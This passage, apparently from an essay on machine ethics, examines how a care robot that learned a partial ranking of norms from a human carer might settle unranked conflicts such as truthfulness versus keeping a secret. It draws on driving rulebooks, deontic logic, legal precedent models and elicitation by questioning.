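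A rulebook that doesn't rank T and P gives no answer to the brother's question, because it makes the truth and the lie incomparable. For the cars, developers filled such gaps by adding priorities until they had a total order, then gave that order to the program that plans the car's path. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already implied, but their proof is no evidence that the new priority is right.

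Later work on driving has often removed such gaps before a dilemma arises. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) require that, for any two rules, either one outranks the other or both have the same rank. Their controller first tries to obey every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rules first and keeps their violations as small as possible. If T and P had the same rank, it would relax them together, and the robot's reply would depend on how a designer had scored a lie relative to a disclosure.

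Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, allows gaps in the rulebook but fills them before planning, "without loss of generality", because no other policy beats the resulting best policy under the original order. That is true, but several policies may be unbeaten under the original order. Here, telling the truth and lying are both unbeaten, and the planner's choice between them depends on how the gaps are filled. That is fine if any unbeaten policy is acceptable, but the robot is supposed to do what the carer would have done.

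### Tolerating small risks

Some conflicts disappear if a system may accept a small risk of violating a norm. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, keeps unranked rules and gives every rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The score for a rule is then

$$\max\{\rho - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

where $\rho$ is the risk of violating the rule and $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable risk. Any risk up to the threshold counts as full compliance.

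In the paper's example, a car doing 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road. The chance rises to 1% if the car slows gently, because some people will think it is letting them cross. Hard braking raises it to 2%, but the car then stops in time. The car could also keep its speed and swerve one metre out of its lane, which would avoid any collision. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should drive on. If the designer accepts no collision risk, the car should swerve if a one-metre deviation from the lane is acceptable, and brake hard otherwise.

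This rulebook does not rank traffic flow against passenger comfort, but that does not matter here because none of the four manoeuvres improves one while worsening the other.

A threshold for acceptable risk could sometimes resolve a conflict between T and P. Suppose the robot could tell the brother to ask his sister himself, with only a 5% chance that he would then guess the truth. A designer who accepted that risk could treat the reply as satisfying both norms. A threshold doesn't help when any refusal would reveal the sister's secret. The designer would also need some other basis for setting it, since the carer's four choices don't show how much risk to a secret he would accept.

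### Acting on what every ranking supports

The robot could consider all the linear extensions of its order, instead of choosing one, and rely on what they have in common. Ertemel shows that when a person has a partial ranking of options, the options that come first in at least one linear extension are exactly the *undominated* ones, meaning those with no other available option ranked above them. The proof extends the earlier argument for open pairs by showing that adding arrows from an undominated option to all the other available ones never creates a circle.

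The result carries over to norms if each option violates exactly one norm, since the best option is then the one that violates the lowest-ranked of the violated norms. Telling the truth and lying are both undominated. If the robot could also end the conversation by knocking over a vase, which violates D, that would be undominated too. Knocking over the vase would be the best option in six of the eleven orders, lying in three and telling the truth in two.

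If the robot had anticipated the question, it could have left the room, as the carer once did. All eleven orders would have supported leaving, even if the user had told it to stay. A robot that relies on agreement among the orders should therefore look ahead for conflicts while it still has an option that violates only a low-ranked norm.

Suppose the robot could compromise by saying that the sister has been thinking about a change, which violates each norm a third as much as a full violation would. This reply violates T less than the lie does and P less than the truth does, so it is undominated when T and P are unranked. But it isn't the best reply under either completion, because the truth is best if T ranks higher and the lie is best if P ranks higher. A robot that is sure the carer chooses lexicographically should drop the compromise. If he weighs his norms instead, the compromise is best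 as long as each norm has less than twice the weight of the other.

Logicians have built the same idea into *deontic logic*, the logic of what an agent ought to do. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, describes a method by Gerhard Brewka that considers every complete ranking of a set of norms. The method works down each ranking from the top, keeping every norm that the agent can satisfy together with those already kept. The agent ought to do whatever every resulting set of norms requires.

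In the brother's case, some sets contain T and the others contain P. The robot therefore has no duty to tell the truth and no duty to keep the secret, but it does have a duty to do one or the other. For example, if the sister is moving to Japan, the robot may not say that she is moving to Canada, because that would both reveal the move and be a lie.

The method is harder to apply to norms with conditions. In one of Hansen's examples, your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend tells you to drive if you go to a party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink with him if you go. Your mother's request has the highest priority and the acquaintance's the lowest. When you arrive at the party, only the requests from your friend and the acquaintance apply, and you could satisfy both. If the method covered only norms already in force, it would have you drink and drive. The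 correct result is that you drive and refuse the drink, so the method must also take into account the norms your own actions would trigger. Hansen finds counterexamples to several attempts to do this before proposing his own.

The main objection to relying on agreement is that it may leave several options and no safe way to wait. Doing nothing until someone decides has consequences. The robot would betray the sister by staying silent, and when the grandson was about to climb the ladder, staying silent risked a fall. The robot therefore has to judge waiting by the norms it would violate, like any other option. Censi and colleagues likewise have no category for situations without an acceptable outcome, because a car must choose the least bad outcome even if all of them are terrible.

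The robot could prefer the option that is easier to correct. It can tell the brother the truth next week if his sister agrees, but it can't make him forget what he has heard. That seems a good reason to lie for now, though a lie may damage his trust even if the robot later corrects it. But it is nearly always harder to restore a secret than to tell the truth later, so a robot that always followed this rule would in practice rank P above T, the priority it was trying not to assume.

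### Treating the dilemma as new law

Judges often have to decide conflicts that no earlier court has decided. John Horty's *reason model* describes how far precedents limit their choices. Canavotto sets out and extends this model in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. A case consists of facts that favour one side or the other, a decision, and a reason for it, which is a set of facts that favour the winner. The decision shows that this reason outranks all the facts on the losing side. The priority also holds if the winner has more in its favour or the loser has less.

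A later court may decide either way unless its decision would contradict a priority from an earlier case. It must decide for a particular side only if every way of deciding for the other would create such a contradiction.

Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, gives an example based on American trade-secrets law:

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
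|---|---|---|---|
| First case | deception, security measures | information available elsewhere, plaintiff told outsiders | plaintiff |
| Second case | bribery | information available elsewhere, plaintiff told outsiders | defendant |
| New case | bribery, security measures | product open to reverse engineering, plaintiff told outsiders | undecided |

The first case doesn't settle the new one, because there was no deception this time and the defendant can point to reverse engineering. The second doesn't settle it either, because the plaintiff took security measures and the information wasn't available elsewhere. The court can therefore decide for either side.

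The robot is in the same position. It never saw the carer have to choose between T and P, so it may tell the truth or lie. But its decision becomes a precedent. If it lies to the brother, it must also lie when another relative asks the same question in the same circumstances, so the family can at least predict what it will do.

A precedent applies to fewer cases than a place in a total order. If the next relative is about to sell his house to live near the sister, that is a further reason to tell the truth, so the earlier lie doesn't settle the matter. This fits Ross's view that neither of two duties should always take priority over the other.

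The disadvantage is that a first decision with no good basis may govern all the similar ones that follow. A judge has the authority to make law, and a higher court can overrule her. The robot, however, was supposed to learn the carer's priorities, so it should keep its own decisions separate from his. Otherwise it might later draw an arrow from P to T, treating its own guess as evidence of the carer's priorities.

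The reason model also takes each priority from a single case and doesn't chain priorities together. If the robot applied this model to norms, the carer's choices of H over T and T over O would not commit the robot to H over O, and it could obey an order to injure someone. So the robot should use precedents only for pairs that its table lists as open.

Horty's original model assumes that the precedents don't contradict one another. Canavotto drops this assumption and requires only that a new decision add no new contradictions. She proves that at least one decision is then always permissible, and that a court never has to decide for both sides at once. Suppose the carer once told a relative a secret, giving as his reason that the relative had asked directly. The relative also had an important decision to make, and the only reason against telling him was that the carer had promised silence.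 On another day, the carer kept a secret because he had promised to, even though the relative had again asked directly. The truth would also have embarrassed someone.

These two choices contradict each other on whether a direct question outranks a promise. When all four considerations apply at once, the robot may not keep the secret because of the promise alone, since the promise would then outrank the direct question and the important decision together, which is a new contradiction. It may keep the secret if it cites both the promise and the embarrassment, or tell the truth if it cites both the direct question and the important decision. So a carer who sometimes contradicts himself can still give useful guidance.

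### Deriving priorities from values

The reason model leaves a court free when no precedent applies. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor think past cases can settle some of these disputes too. *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) summarises Bench-Capon and Sartor's theory. Each fact that favours one side is a reason to decide for that side, and deciding for that reason promotes a social value. For example, deciding for a plaintiff because he took security measures promotes the value of taking reasonable steps to protect one's own interests. When a court prefers one reason to another, it shows a preference between the values behind them. That preference applies to any other reasons that promote the same values, even if no court has compared those reasons.

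This would give the robot an answer, but the answer depends on which values an engineer assigns to the norms. One engineer might decide that obeying people and keeping their confidences both respect their control over their own affairs. Because the carer put T above O, truthfulness would then outrank that control, so T would outrank P and the robot would tell the brother. Another engineer might decide that keeping confidences, like preventing injury, protects people. Because the carer put H above T, protection would then outrank truthfulness, so P would outrank T and the robot would lie.

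Both assignments are consistent with all four scenes, although the first needs a separate ranking of P above O because they now serve the same value. The robot's uncertainty about its norms has become uncertainty about its values. The theory should work better for a robot with many norms and few values, because a bad assignment would soon contradict something the carer did. Chorley and Bench-Capon leave open whether values determine the importance of reasons. They ran experiments on trade-secrets law and caution that a few cases from one field can't give a definitive answer.

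In the CATE software, a person builds a theory by adding preferences between rules. CATE labels each one to show whether it comes from a case, a preference between values, or an arbitrary choice, so arbitrary priorities remain identifiable. This labeling would be useful in any robot. CATE also rejects any preference that contradicts the rest of the theory.

The labels don't cover everything, however. CATE also turns the theory into a program that applies its rules in a fixed order. To set that order, it sorts the rules into those that always win, those that always lose, and those that win some conflicts and lose others. From the robot's four scenes, H and P would go into the winning group, T into the mixed group, and O and D into the losing group. If the program applies the groups in that order, it applies P before T even though no one entered a preference between them.

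### Default rules

A designer can also decide in advance how the robot should treat open pairs. Lawyers have three old maxims for conflicts between laws: the law from the higher authority prevails, the later law prevails, and the more specific law prevails.

These maxims can disagree about the brother's question. Suppose the manufacturer programmed the robot to be honest, and the daughter asked for secrecy last week. If the manufacturer has more authority than the family, the first maxim favours the truth. The second favours the lie because the daughter's request is more recent. The third doesn't clearly favour the lie, even though her request concerns a single fact. One norm is clearly more specific than another only if it applies to some of the situations the other covers and to no others. The request for secrecy also forbids leaving her letters where her brother can see them, which the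 honesty norm doesn't cover because it involves no false statement.

A designer who adopts the maxims therefore has to rank them, but no fixed ranking is obviously right. Hansen points out that an officer in the field may sometimes override her superior's command because of unexpected circumstances.

The maxims also suit explicit instructions better than norms that a robot has learned by watching. Unlike a statute, the carer's honesty has no author or date, so the robot can't tell whether he adopted it before or after his respect for secrets.

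Default rules have an advantage over accidental tie-breakers such as alphabetical order, because people can read them in advance, object to them and change them. If the robot also records each time it uses a default, someone can later check whether the carer would have agreed. A default is a reasonable last resort when a decision can't wait, provided nobody mistakes it for something the robot learned.

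### Asking the carer

The robot could have avoided all this if someone had asked the carer. One question about T and P would have settled the brother's case, although finding the whole ranking can take four. The engineer could start by asking whether T or P ranks higher. If the carer says T, the four remaining orders differ only in where D ranks, and two more questions will settle that. If he says P, seven orders remain, and she needs two or three more questions. If all eleven orders are equally likely, she needs about 3.5 questions on average, which is the minimum possible.

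A question about T and D would divide the orders just as evenly, 7 to 4, but the answer would never change what the robot does if truthfulness and avoiding damage can't conflict. The question about H and P divides them less evenly, 8 to 3, but someone could be injured if the robot gets that pair wrong. An engineer with time for only one question should consider how likely each conflict is and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how many orders the answer would rule out.

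Asking questions is especially efficient for the robot that learned ten norms in a home and ten in a hospital. The engineer can merge the two lists by repeatedly asking which list's highest remaining norm comes first, which takes at most 19 questions. Any method that uses yes-or-no questions needs at least 18 to guarantee finding the right order among the 184,756 that fit what the robot learned.

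Finding the right ranking can take many questions even when few rankings are possible. Berendsohn cites a result by Michael Fredman that some sets of about $n$ possible orders require about $n$ comparisons. For example, suppose an engineer has a standard ranking of 20 norms and knows that the carer's ranking is either the same or differs by one swap of neighbouring norms. Five questions would be enough if each could halve the list of 20 possible orders, but each can test only one possible swap, so she may need 19. This can't happen when the possible orders are exactly the linear extensions of a partial order, as they are for the robot.

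The best time to ask is before the robot takes over. Once the brother is waiting for an answer, there may be no time, and the question could reveal the secret to anyone who overhears it. The robot's table already lists the open pairs, so the engineer can go through them with the carer while he still works there. Since these conflicts haven't happened in the household, she has to invent them.

Invented dilemmas have some advantages. Whoever invents the dilemma can make sure that only two norms matter, rule out escapes such as leaving the room, and change one detail at a time. They can also ask about conflicts that the carer would work hard to avoid, which the robot might never see however long it watched him.

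His answers may still be a poor guide to what he would do. He can say he would lie to protect a secret without having to face the brother. He may fill in details the engineer left out, such as whether the sister plans to tell her family soon. The wording could also affect his answers, as it did in the studies by Landy and colleagues. The engineer should also let him say that neither norm comes first, in case he has no ranking.

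Mistakes also accumulate. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, four answers are all correct only 66% of the time. If the engineer tests each conflict with three different stories and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting all four conflicts right rises to 89%, but she needs 12 answers instead of four. This assumes the mistakes are independent, and more stories won't help if the carer misjudges himself in the same way every time.

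A wrong interview answer can also look like a well-supported priority once it is in the table. The robot should therefore record which priorities come from observed choices and which from interviews. If it later sees someone with the same priorities face the real conflict, it can check the answer.

If nobody asked the carer in time, the robot can tell him afterwards what happened and ask what he would have done. A real case has details that an invented one lacks. But he will also know how it turned out, and if the lie hurt the brother, the carer may find it easy to say that he would have told the truth.
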